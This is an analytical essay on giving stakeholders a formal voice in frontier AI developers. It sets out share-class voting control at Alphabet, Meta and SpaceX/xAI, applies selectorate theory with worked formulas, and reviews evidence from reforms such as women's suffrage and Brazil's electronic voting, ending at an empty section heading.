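# Broad stakeholder representation in the governance of frontier AI developers

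## Who controls a frontier AI developer, and what a formal say would mean

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. There are few such companies. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and within each, even fewer people make the major decisions. A controller is a person or small group who can decide what such a company builds, releases or withholds. A stakeholder is any person or organization materially affected by those decisions, whether or not they own part of the company. Examples include an employee, a paying user, a translator who loses work to a chatbot, and a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with a model's help.

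Proposals for broad stakeholder representation would give some of these people a formal voice, meaning a right that law, a company charter or a contract fixes in advance. This may be a right to give an opinion before a decision, vote on it, veto it, or appoint and remove the people who make it. Strikes, press campaigns and resignations can also move a company, but they are not a formal voice because no rule obliges the company to respond. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) uses the narrower term "public stakeholders" for people outside the firm who depend on its products, are affected by them or have an interest in them. That leaves out employees, who often know the most about a model before its release.

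Controllers make five kinds of decision. They decide whether to train a more capable model and when to release it. They choose its safeguards, such as the tests it must pass and the requests it should refuse. They also decide who gets access to the full version, which may be everyone or a short list of customers, and who receives the gains. These choices involve trading one person's benefit against another's risk, and controllers sometimes say so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained his company's approach to guardrails by saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) starts from this remark in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*.

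### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company. So the chief executive answers to the board, and the board answers to the shareholders. In an ordinary American company, nobody else is part of this chain, and employees and users have no vote unless they own shares.

The simplest arrangement gives each share one vote. Many technology founders prefer to issue classes of shares with unequal votes, keeping the shares with more votes for themselves and selling those with fewer to the public. A founder can then own a small part of a company and still choose its whole board. The Nasdaq stock exchange calls a company a "controlled company" if one holder has most of the votes, and exempts it from the usual rule that a majority of directors be independent of the company.

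A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This status alone does not change who picks the directors, and it gives the affected people no vote or board seat. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but Anthropic has added a trust and OpenAI a foundation, each with powers to appoint directors, so the vote calculations below do not apply to them.

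### Who holds the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has three classes of share. A Class B share carries ten votes, a Class A share one and a Class C share none, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). On April 6, 2026, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held 52.7% of the votes, Page with 27.4% and Brin with 25.3%. Page's votes came from about 389 million shares, all Class B. The asset manager BlackRock had about 357 million Class A shares in its most recent filing, which gave it 2.5% of the votes.

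Larry Page and Sergey Brin can choose Alphabet's board because together they hold most of the shareholder voting power. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, shareholders elect all ten directors every year, by a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, and can remove any director with or without cause. Other shareholders can vote too, but Page and Brin can outvote them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1% of the voting power, and the board can dismiss him.

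Mark Zuckerberg alone controls a majority of the votes at Meta, which makes it a "controlled company", as its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) acknowledges. In a letter to its fellow shareholders, NorthStar Asset Management (2026) puts his share at about 61% of the votes on 14% of the economic interest. Meta has chosen to keep a majority of independent directors, which Nasdaq does not require it to do, but Zuckerberg's votes still elect them. Other shareholders would not gain immediate control if he lost his majority. If the class of shares with extra votes falls below half of the total vote, Meta's charter switches the board to staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors in any year.

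xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2, 2026, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX more tightly than Zuckerberg controls Meta. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its first public sale of shares, the company expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, or 82.3% if the banks handling it bought all the extra shares on offer to them. SpaceX (2026) has since confirmed that the sale took place, and either figure comes to more than four-fifths of the votes. Musk is also chief executive and chairman. And he has a second lock on the company: the holders of Class B shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, so he could lose his majority of the combined vote and still choose most of the directors.

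Employees at these companies often own stock, but any votes they have come from being shareholders rather than employees. At Meta, staff below the top officers acquired about 61.6 million shares in 2025 as part of their pay, each with one vote. Alphabet asked its shareholders in 2026 to add 200 million shares to its stock award plan, all of them Class C, which carry no vote. Meta employees who hold shares vote as small investors, on the same terms as a pension fund and with the same interest in the share price. If they sell their shares, they lose their vote, though the company's decisions affect them as much as before.

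Outside shareholders have tried to change the rules. The ballot for Alphabet's June 2026 meeting included proposals for one vote per share and for board oversight of AI, according to Boardroom Alpha (2026), a firm that tracks company boards. Alphabet's board recommended voting against every shareholder proposal. NorthStar Asset Management proposed one vote per share at Meta's meeting in May. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reported that shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals there. Because Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes, that result is weak evidence of what the other shareholders thought. Another proposal, described in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, which runs a platform for investors, would have Meta publish results separately for each share class so that people could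 see how the others voted. Both Meta proposals were requests, so even if NorthStar's had passed, the board would still have had to design the change.

Controllers have an argument for this arrangement. According to Webull, Musk told *The Economist* in July that he needs control so that he can concentrate on the next five to ten years, because public companies face constant pressure for good quarterly results. The argument also applies to safety, since a controller whom nobody can dismiss is free to hold back a profitable model. But he is also free to ignore everyone who urges him to do so. Voting power alone doesn't determine which he will do, and advocates of broader representation have to show that widening the vote would improve on the controller's judgement.

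### Forms of formal voice, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, but a council of employees and users believes the model needs three more months of testing. The council's options depend on the kind of right it holds.

The weakest right is consultation, which requires the company to ask for the council's opinion but lets it release on schedule whatever the answer. Cohen and Suzor draw on Sherry Arnstein, who observed in 1969 that powerholders who only consult citizens keep the right to judge whether the citizens' recommendations are legitimate or feasible. The company also usually chooses the question, so the council might be asked about the wording of the release notes but never about the release date. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners in which commercial laboratories tended to seek quick public input on narrow points, and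 seldom involved the public early on, when they were deciding what problem a product should solve.

Advice that the company must answer is a little stronger. The developer can still go ahead, but it has to give the council its reasons, preferably in writing and in public. This barely hinders a controller who is determined to proceed, but it leaves a record of the company's reasons, and a court or a journalist can hold the company to them if the model later does harm.

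A council with a minority vote might fill three seats on a ten-member board. A majority is six, so its directors need to win over three of the other seven, which is possible only if those seven don't always vote together. The same arithmetic applies to the shareholder votes above. At Meta and SpaceX, the minority can never change the result because one holder has more than half the votes. At Alphabet, the remaining 47.3% of the votes decide the result only when Page and Brin vote differently. A minority vote is worth most to people who have some prospect of joining what political scientists call the winning coalition, the supporters a leader cannot do without. Minority directors also get to read the board's papers, which may matter more than the vote.

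With a veto, the council can block the release. It cannot order three months of testing, but it can refuse consent until the company agrees to that testing. The veto applies only to the decisions on the list, so a veto over public release would leave the company free to keep using the model internally.

The strongest right is to appoint and remove the people in charge. It affects every decision, including those that nobody thought to list, because an executive who wants to stay in office has to guess what the holders of the right will tolerate. But it is slow to use and poorly suited to individual decisions, since few people would dismiss a chief executive over one release date.

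This ordering holds only when other things are equal. A veto over a trivial matter is worth less than a minority vote on every decision. Cohen and Suzor name three conditions that people need to contest a company's decisions at all: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources. Independent information seems especially important with AI models, because a council that knows only what the company tells it about a model's dangers will probably approve the release, whatever its formal rights.

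### Rights inside the firm and rights through an outside body

All the rights in the example are exercised inside the company. People can also have a voice through an outside body that the company must satisfy before it acts. A licensing board, for instance, has legal power to grant, refuse or withdraw permission for an activity, and some of its members may come from the general public. Such a board can stop a release, though it has no role in choosing the chief executive.

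The two routes have different weaknesses. People inside a company see its plans early, but their rights bind only that company, and a rival may release a similar model the following week. Their rights can also be removed by changing the document that contains them. A company usually needs a shareholder vote to amend its charter, and SpaceX warned investors that Musk would control the outcome of matters that require one. An outside body can bind every developer at once, and the people who control a company cannot vote it away. However, it sees less of each company's plans, sees them later, and depends on a government willing to support it.

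Meta is a small working example of the second route. It has a consent order, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Directors on Meta's audit and privacy committee must meet the order's independence requirements as well as the usual ones. The committee oversees the privacy programme Meta adopted under the order and the choice of an outside assessor, who reviews the programme every two years. Zuckerberg's 61% of the vote exempts Meta from several of Nasdaq's independence rules, but not from the order's requirements.

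OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an outside body without legal power. They will fund it, and it will coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, while no such agency oversees the AI version. If she is right, a seat on the new authority would give the public only consultation, or at best an advisory role.

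### Entitlement and effect

People who want wider representation give two reasons for it, which they tend not to separate. The first is that people are entitled to a say in decisions that could harm them, even if every decision would come out the same. Responding to Altman's remark about accepting some bad things, Austin writes, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

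The other reason is that controllers will behave better if they answer to more people. The polls do little to support this causal claim. They record what people tell a pollster, and those people's representatives might decide differently once they had seen the company's documents and faced pressure from a close competitor.

The two reasons for broad representation, that people are entitled to a say and that their say would change how a company behaves, are separate in practice. A company can win acceptance for a decision by consulting people and then do exactly what it had planned. Cohen and Suzor describe technology companies that use democratic language to gain legitimacy while real chances to take part remain scarce. Conversely, a regulator with no public members can force a company to change course. A wider vote also doesn't necessarily lead to more caution, since employees paid in shares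 may want an early release and users may want a model that refuses less. None of this undermines the claim about entitlement, but the claim about conduct would fail if the record showed that companies with broad representation behaved just like companies without it.

Testing that second claim requires some agreement on what counts as a change in conduct. It would plainly count if a developer delayed or cancelled a release, added a safeguard it had not planned or kept one it had meant to drop, or shared a gain with people who had no claim on it as owners, or if a leader lost office. New committees do not count by themselves. Meta set up a risk and strategy committee in June 2025, and Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee that October. Both consist of directors who owe their seats to the controllers' votes, and they would count only if a product came out later or safer because of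 them.

Even a plain case needs a comparison, because a company that delays a model after its council objects may have been about to delay it anyway. Counting vetoes can also understate a right's effect. Cohen and Suzor argue that the mere prospect of a challenge gives powerholders a reason to respond, and a controller who expects a veto may quietly drop the plan that would have provoked it, leaving no vote or refusal on record. Better evidence comes from comparing similar companies with and without the right, or the same company before and after it gained one.

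## How the number of necessary supporters shapes what a leader does

Selectorate theory, a political science theory about what leaders do to stay in office, predicts that a leader who needs the support of many people will spend more on things that benefit everyone, while one who needs only a few will spend more on favours for those few. Four political scientists developed it to explain differences between governments, and *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) gives the fullest account. If the prediction also holds for AI developers, controllers who needed the support of more people would spend more on things that benefit everyone.

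### The leader, the challenger and the people who choose

In the theory, a leader wants to stay in office and a challenger wants to replace her. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with a recognised part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support she needs. In a democracy, S is the number of adult citizens and W is roughly a majority of those who vote. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, describes the selectorate of a one-party state as the party's members and the winning coalition as its central committee.

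A right to vote does not guarantee a place in the selectorate. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, a member of the selectorate also has some chance of joining a winning coalition and sharing its rewards. In a talk that appears in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used a looser term, the "nominal selectorate", for everyone with at least a legal say. He counted shareholders in this group and said that the theory covers corporations as well as governments.

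The number of necessary supporters (W) can also be much smaller than the number of voters suggests. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an online overview of the theory, quotes the 2003 book's example of a parliament with two parties and one member per district. The prime minister needs the support of half the members, and each member needs half the voters in a district, so the prime minister needs only a quarter of all voters. By the same arithmetic, another layer of delegates would reduce this to an eighth.

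The leader has a budget, which she can spend on public goods or private goods. Public goods, such as national defence and fair courts, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and jobs for relatives, go only to members of the winning coalition. At an AI developer, a safeguard that protects everyone would be close to a public good, and a grant of shares to a director would be a private good.

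Most policies combine benefits that reach everyone with benefits that leaders can give to some people and refuse to others. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) takes an example from Robert Bates's research on farming in Africa. Many governments there made farmers sell their crops to a state board at a fixed price, usually below the world price. A higher price would have helped every farmer. Instead, the governments offered cheap loans, subsidised fertiliser and irrigation, which they could give to some farmers and refuse to others.

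### Why a large coalition favours public goods

A public good costs the same however many supporters enjoy it, but a leader has to buy private goods separately for each supporter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. A leader with ten supporters can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. With a hundred supporters, she can give each only $10, so they prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when there are fifty of them.

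According to the University of Chicago slides, if a public good costs p and is worth 1 to each citizen, the leader provides it only when p is less than W, the number of supporters the leader needs. The size of the population makes no difference. Suppose the good costs 100 and the country has a million people, so its total value is 10,000 times its cost. A leader who needs seven supporters still won't provide it, because the same money gives each of them about 14 in private goods.

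In these examples the leader has to choose between providing the public good and not providing it. More realistically, she can choose how much of each good to provide, and supporters get less satisfaction from an extra unit of something they already have plenty of. As an illustration, suppose a supporter values x units of the public good and g units of the private good at √x + √g. A unit of the public good costs p and a unit of the private good costs 1. If the leader spends her whole budget, then

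px + Wg = R

She does best for her supporters when the last dollar she spends on either good adds the same amount to each supporter's satisfaction. In symbols, 1/(2p√x) = 1/(2W√g), which simplifies to g = (p/W)²x. Substituting this into the budget gives the share that she spends on the public good:

px/R = W/(W + p)

If p is 100, a leader with seven supporters spends 6.5% of her budget on the public good. With 100 supporters she spends 50%, and with 10,000 she spends 99%. She doesn't have to care more about the public for this to happen, because she only wants to satisfy her supporters as cheaply as possible.

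### When a larger coalition does not change the budget

The illustration assumes that supporters will readily accept more of one good in place of the other. Suppose instead that they value the two goods at a·ln x + (1 − a)·ln g, where a is a number between 0 and 1. The leader then does best when a/(px) = (1 − a)/(Wg), and she spends the fraction a of her budget on the public good whatever W is. If a is 0.3, a leader with seven supporters and a leader with 10,000 both spend 30% on the public good. The leader with more supporters just divides the other 70% into smaller portions.

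The effect can reverse. If supporters value the goods at −1/x − 1/g, they want something closer to a fixed balance between the two, and the share spent on the public good is √p/(√p + √W). With p at 100, this share falls from 79% for seven supporters to 9% for 10,000, because the leader has to spend more on private goods to keep each supporter's portion from becoming too small.

These cases do not contradict the formal result in the 2002 article, which is about quantities of goods rather than shares of spending. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive that x/g, the amount of public good relative to each supporter's private good, rises with W, as it does in all three illustrations. They also write that public goods take up a larger proportion of spending as W rises, but this claim requires a further assumption about what supporters want.

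The last two formulas need a small change before they can go into the full model, because they treat having no private goods as infinitely bad. Giving everyone a little private income from another source fixes this, and barely changes the shares if that income is small enough. So anyone using the theory to argue for broader representation still faces the difficulty that what a leader does depends on whether the people the leader needs would accept a public benefit in place of a private one, as well as on how many of them there are.

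### Why supporters stay loyal

So far the leader has spent her whole budget, but she can usually keep some of it. A challenger can promise to spend everything he has on his supporters in his first round in office, but he can't credibly promise to keep them as supporters afterwards. His offer is therefore worth less than it looks, and the leader can beat it without spending her whole budget.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the challenger's difficulty through affinity, their term for anything that makes someone prefer one leader to another, from personal friendship to a shared ideology. People already know who is close to the present leader, but they learn who is close to the challenger only once he is in office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people closest to him, who might not include someone who helped him win. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition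 is W/S.

To find out how much the leader must spend, suppose she spends m in every round. Let v(m, W) be the value to a supporter of the best mixture of goods that m can buy for a coalition of size W. Let u(m, W) be the value of the public goods in that mixture, which is all that people outside the coalition receive. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about the next round compared with the present one. The leader survives by spending the amount m that makes the two sides of this condition equal:

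v(m, W) + affinity = (1 − δ)·v(R, W) + δ·[(W/S)·v(m, W) + (1 − W/S)·u(m, W)]

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write the same condition with every term on one side. The affinity term is for the member of the leader's coalition who is least attached to her, and so easiest for the challenger to win over. They focus on cases where affinities are very small.

The left side is what the supporter gets per round by staying loyal, and the right side is the average value of defecting. The first term on the right is the challenger's opening offer, v(R, W), on which he spends the whole budget. It has a weight of only 1 − δ because it lasts for one round. The bracketed term is what the supporter can expect in every later round. With probability W/S the supporter has a place in the new coalition and receives both kinds of goods, and otherwise he receives only the public goods. The new leader also spends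 m in those later rounds, because he faces the same problem as the old one.

If a leader needs the support of four people out of seven, a supporter who defects has a 57% chance of a place in the next coalition. If she needs four out of 4,000, the chance is 0.1%. A supporter in the larger selectorate is therefore much more reluctant to leave, even if the challenger's opening offer is generous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the loyalty norm, though it doesn't depend on gratitude or a sense of duty.

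The University of Chicago slides include a simpler version of the model for when public goods are too expensive for either candidate to offer. In this version, the challenger can't guarantee a defector even the first payment, so every member of the selectorate can expect R/S from him on average. The leader has to pay each of her W supporters just over that amount. This costs her W/S of the budget, or 57% when she needs four people out of seven and 0.1% when she needs four out of 4,000. The formulas imply that the leader keeps more as S grows, although one summary slide shows her keeping less.

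A leader can also give less to supporters who care a lot about the future, because they have more to lose from exclusion. This effect can strengthen over time. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2024) predict that leaders provide fewer benefits the longer they stay in power, and that a larger share of those benefits are private goods. In the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita explained that leaders gradually remove the people they distrust, and those who remain become more confident of keeping their places.

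This argument is weaker when supporters have little to lose. A general with his own troops or a businessman with his own fortune may do well under any leader, and he would lose less by being excluded from the next coalition than would an official who depends on the leader for a salary.

### Widening the selectorate and widening the coalition

The effects of S and W are easier to compare with numbers. As a further illustration, suppose supporters again value the goods at √x + √g, with p at 100, δ at 0.5 and no affinities. The leader must then spend the following fraction of her budget:

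m/R = [(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S − δ(1 − W/S)·W/(W + p))]²

The table applies this formula to four selectorates. Every figure after the first column is a percentage, and the last three columns are shares of the whole budget.

| Supporters the leader needs | Defector's chance of a place | Total the leader must spend | Spent on the public good | Left for the leader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 of 7 | 57 | 50 | 1.9 | 50 |
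| 4 of 4,000 | 0.1 | 26 | 1.0 | 74 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 56 | 19 | 44 |
| 2,000 of 4,000 | 50 | 95 | 91 | 5 |

If the selectorate grows from seven people to 4,000 but the leader still needs only four supporters, the amount she must spend roughly halves. Each of the four gets about half as much in private goods, and everyone gets about half as much of the public good, so the reform leaves everyone except the leader worse off.

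Widening the coalition has the opposite effect. When the leader needs 2,000 people out of 4,000, she has to spend almost all her budget, and most of it goes on the public good. W also matters separately from the ratio W/S. A defector's chance of a place is 50% in both the selectorate of 100 and the selectorate of 4,000, but private goods for 2,000 people cost much more than for 50.

The leader does not have to keep the leftover money for herself. In the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita mentioned civic-minded projects as well as Swiss bank accounts as possible uses. The theory doesn't predict which she will choose, because it explains only what she must do to keep her position.

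The leader, her supporters and the people outside the coalition do not all want the same reform. The leader wants a small W and a large S. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe her ideal system as autocracy with universal suffrage, which implies rigged elections. People outside the coalition want a large W and a small S. The leader's current supporters also want a small S, since a larger one would weaken their bargaining position, but their view of W depends on how large it already is.

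In the illustration with a selectorate of 4,000, a supporter's welfare falls as W rises from four to about 190, because more people share the private goods. It then begins to rise because the leader has to spend more to keep her coalition together. But even when W reaches 2,000, each supporter gets less than two-fifths of what the original four had. Those four would have no reason to agree to the first increase in W, and the reform may require their agreement.

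The four authors report that data on governments generally support their predictions, but *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) argues that their statistical method biased the results.

### When a higher threshold protects the leader

In the model, a leader becomes more accountable as the number of votes needed to replace her rises, but only up to about half the selectorate. Beyond that point she becomes less accountable, because she needs fewer supporters to block a challenger. Suppose ten people choose the leader. If a challenger needs eight votes to replace her, she can survive by keeping three supporters, since the challenger can then get no more than seven. If the challenger needs only six, she must keep five.

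Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a blocking equilibrium, which appears when W, the number of supporters needed to hold power, is greater than (S + 1)/2, where S is the number of people eligible to be supporters. The leader then needs only S − W + 1 people to block a challenger, so raising W makes her coalition smaller, and she goes back to rewarding supporters with private goods. This result assumes that the leader stays in office until a challenger assembles his own coalition. If her supporters could remove her without agreeing on a successor, this kind of blocking coalition would disappear.

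The distinction matters in drafting a charter. A high threshold for choosing a new chief executive protects the existing one. If four-fifths of a broad council must agree on a replacement, she can stay with the support of just over a fifth. She would depend on many more people if she had to win a majority every year to remain in office.

### What this means for broader representation

A reform can give more people a nominal vote without making the leader need more people's support. *The Logic of Political Survival* uses Afghanistan's interim government under Hamid Karzai as an example. It looked more inclusive because it required the support of tribal leaders and held out the prospect of elections. But Karzai still needed only a few supporters from a small pool of tribal leaders, and the book predicted that those leaders would deliver votes in blocs if elections took place. Millions of people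 could therefore vote without Karzai needing their individual support.

Something similar could happen at an AI developer. Suppose all of a company's users elect the council from the earlier example, which fills three of the ten board seats. If the other seven directors always support the chief executive, W is still the six directors she needs to keep her job, so she has no new reason to satisfy the users even though many more people can vote.

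Now suppose that she also needs the approval of a majority of the council each year. If the council has 20 members, she needs 11 of them as well as six directors, so W rises from six to 17 without any more users getting the vote. In the first illustration above, with square-root preferences and p at 100, the share of spending on the public good would rise from about 6% to about 15%.

Seventeen council members are still few enough for the chief executive to reward privately. The chief executive could offer them paid positions, early access to products or invitations to important meetings, and ignore the millions of users who elected them. Users would have more influence if council members needed their votes to keep their seats and could lose those seats for accepting such favours. Even then, a council member might need the support of only a small, organised group of users.

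Counting the seats on a council is therefore a poor way to measure W. *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, which assesses the theory's application to autocracies, questions how useful the theory's two central concepts are where formal rules for replacing leaders don't exist or don't matter. The same problem arises for any organisation whose written rules differ from the way it works. Identifying the people a leader needs requires knowing who could make her lose her job by withdrawing support, and whether they could act before she replaced them.

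## What happened when governments had to answer to more people

Governments that answer to more people tend to spend more on health and education. Showing that broader accountability causes the higher spending is harder, because countries with broader electorates also tend to be richer and to have freer newspapers and more independent courts. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing many countries and by following individual reforms that gave a specific group a vote or an office.

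### How the 2003 book measured coalitions

Nobody has a list of the people each government depends on, so in *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated W, the number of supporters a leader needs, from general features of a country's politics. A country scores one point each for having a civilian government, choosing its chief executive through some kind of competition, opening that office to people outside a ruling family, and having fully competitive political parties, which gives W five possible values. S, the size of the selectorate, has only three, which depend on how the country selects its legislature. Clarke and Stone quote the book's own description of these measures as "crude and primitive".

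The index doesn't count the supporters a leader needs, so a junta of five officers and a junta of fifty can get the same score. The data therefore can't be used to test what happens when a leader who needed six supporters comes to need 17. They are also poorly suited to separating the theory's two main ideas, because W and W/S, the ratio behind the loyalty norm, have a correlation of 0.99 and are the same variable for statistical purposes.

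The results still looked impressive. In a regression (a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with several others) on 2,373 observations, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with extra public spending worth about 2.3% of national income. The book also credited the largest coalitions with almost 13.5 more years of life expectancy and 20% to 40% less adult illiteracy. Clarke and Stone quote its boldest claim, a thought experiment about growth in which two countries start with $2,000 a head and differ only in their institutions. After a century, the large-coalition country has $23,627 a head and the other still has $2,000.

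The book reported that leaders stay in office longest when they have a small coalition and a large selectorate. According to a review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, autocrats stay in power roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, and good policies often shorten a leader's time in office. This fits the theory's account of loyalty, but term limits and regular elections would also shorten democratic leaders' time in office, whatever the size of the coalition. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* argues that flaws in measuring W and S leave the book's claims about survival in doubt.

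### The statistical objection and the reply

W has a correlation of about 0.8 with ordinary measures of democracy, so the book needed evidence that W mattered separately. The usual method is to put both variables into one regression, which estimates the effect of each from only the variation they don't share. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, and put only the unpredicted remainder into the main regression. That remainder is uncorrelated with W, so the regression attributed to W all the variation it shared with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate for W is the same as if democracy had been left out.

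When Clarke and Stone put the original variables back, the spending result reversed. The largest coalitions were now associated with lower public spending than the smallest, by about 4.5% of national income. The growth effect disappeared, and the gain in life expectancy fell to less than a quarter of the book's figure. Of the 70 estimates they checked, 28 were no longer statistically significant (distinguishable from chance) and another five were significant in the opposite direction. A few held up or grew stronger, including those for investment, trade and the number of doctors. Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, from the political scientist Bingham Powell. Of the 29 results using that measure, two supported the theory and ten contradicted it.

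In their spending table, a larger selectorate goes with more spending, both in the book's version and in the corrected one, although the theory predicts less. They don't discuss this additional difficulty.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledged the methodological error but maintained their conclusion. They ran new tests that directly controlled for other elements of democracy. W had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

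The new tests answer the charge of a faulty technique, but W still does not count supporters. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained sceptical because of these measurement problems. They cite earlier work by Hanson, who found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W adds anything to standard measures of political rights and competition. This matters for applying the theory to companies, because a company can write a voting rule into its charter but cannot copy a free press or an opposition party. If those account for most of the benefits of answering to more people, the voting rule alone may achieve little.

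The best recent evidence for the theory comes from two of its creators. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) rebuilt W from Varieties of Democracy, a large dataset on political institutions. They compared how well the new measure and eight common indicators of regime type accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally did better, even among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone, which makes it less likely that W is merely another name for democracy. However, a better fit doesn't establish that W affects what governments provide.

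Michael Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths, which matter more than spending. International comparisons often leave out autocracies that performed well, because those countries' figures are missing, and Ross corrected for this and other flaws. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go to people on middle and higher incomes.

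The cross-country research links competitive selection of leaders to the supply of many public goods, but it doesn't show how much of that link is due to the number of supporters. The growth claim in the 2003 book should be set aside.

### Autocracies that served the public

Several East Asian governments are hard for the theory to explain because they brought fast growth and rising welfare while depending on very few people. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) compares Taiwan after 1949, South Korea after 1961, China before and after 1978, Vietnam after 1986, and North Korea. North Korea behaves much as the theory predicts. Its rulers rely on family members, party elites and military officials, and protect them at everyone else's expense.

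The other cases don't fit the theory. China and Vietnam changed their economic policies dramatically, with no corresponding change in the size of the winning coalition (W) or the selectorate (S) as the 2003 book measured them. In Taiwan and South Korea, narrow alliances between the state and industry led to public goods, although most people had no real political power. Hanson and Gallagher conclude that who belongs to the coalition and what they want matter more than its size.

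Gallagher and Hanson add that rulers have to worry about people with no vote, who may revolt. A ruler can respond with police, with schools and clinics, or with both. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolution to the theory, but their model puts education and free speech in one category of public goods, so it cannot represent a government that provides education while suppressing free speech, as China has done for decades.

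Six cases cannot overturn an average tendency across the world, especially when several are famous for their success, but they do fit a broader pattern. Gallagher and Hanson cite research by Almeida and Ferreira, who found both the best and the worst economic performances among authoritarian states. Answering to few people seems to make a government less predictable, and the result depends heavily on what those few people want.

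### Reforms that gave people a vote

Studies of a single reform avoid some of these problems because they compare places that are alike except for the date or terms of the change. American states, for example, gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) tracks spending and deaths in each state before and after the change and compares them with those in the other states.

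Local public health spending rose by roughly a third within a year of a state law giving women the vote. The money paid for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. States mostly chose when to pass these laws, so growing support for reform might have led to both women's suffrage and better public health. The suddenness of the changes after the laws passed counts against this explanation, as does the fact that deaths fell only from infectious childhood diseases that better hygiene could prevent. Rising incomes would probably have reduced deaths from other causes too.

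Brazil extended the vote without changing anyone's legal rights. Its old paper ballots required people to write down a candidate's name or number, and many voters with little schooling left them blank or made mistakes that invalidated them. Electronic machines guided voters through the process and showed them the candidate's photograph. In 1998, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got the machines. Thomas Fujiwara's *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. The machines led to valid votes from more than a tenth of those who turned out, mainly less-educated people, whose votes would otherwise have been invalid.

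To test whether policy changed too, Fujiwara used differences in when states made the switch. States with more of their voters in large municipalities made more of it in 1998, and the rest caught up in 2002. The reform raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, an increase of about a third. Among mothers with little schooling, the share with more than seven prenatal visits rose by seven percentage points and the share of low-weight births fell by half a percentage point. More-educated mothers, who relied less on public care, saw no such improvement. This evidence is weaker than the comparison at the 40,500 line because it covers only 26 states and the federal district and assumes that nothing else changed on the same schedule.

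Both reforms gave politicians new people to please, as selectorate theory requires, but the size of the coalition does not explain the results well. In the square-root illustration used earlier, raising W by a tenth can never raise the public good's share of the budget by more than a tenth. Brazilian health spending rose by about three times as much, although the comparison is loose because health care is only one public good. Fujiwara attributes the rise to the new voters being poorer and depending more on public clinics. Miller similarly argues that women placed more weight on child welfare than men did, and that politicians moved towards them. Adding the same number of voters who resembled the existing ones might have changed very little in either case.

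When more people get the vote, those still without one may gain much less. Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker (2015), in *Municipal Housekeeping*, attributed up to a third of the growth in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the constitutional amendment that gave women the vote nationally. But the American South still kept most Black citizens from voting, and spending on white schools there grew far faster than spending on Black schools, so women's suffrage widened the racial gap. Although most textbooks treat schools as a public good, officials could easily provide them mainly to the children of voters.

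### Reforms that reserved an office

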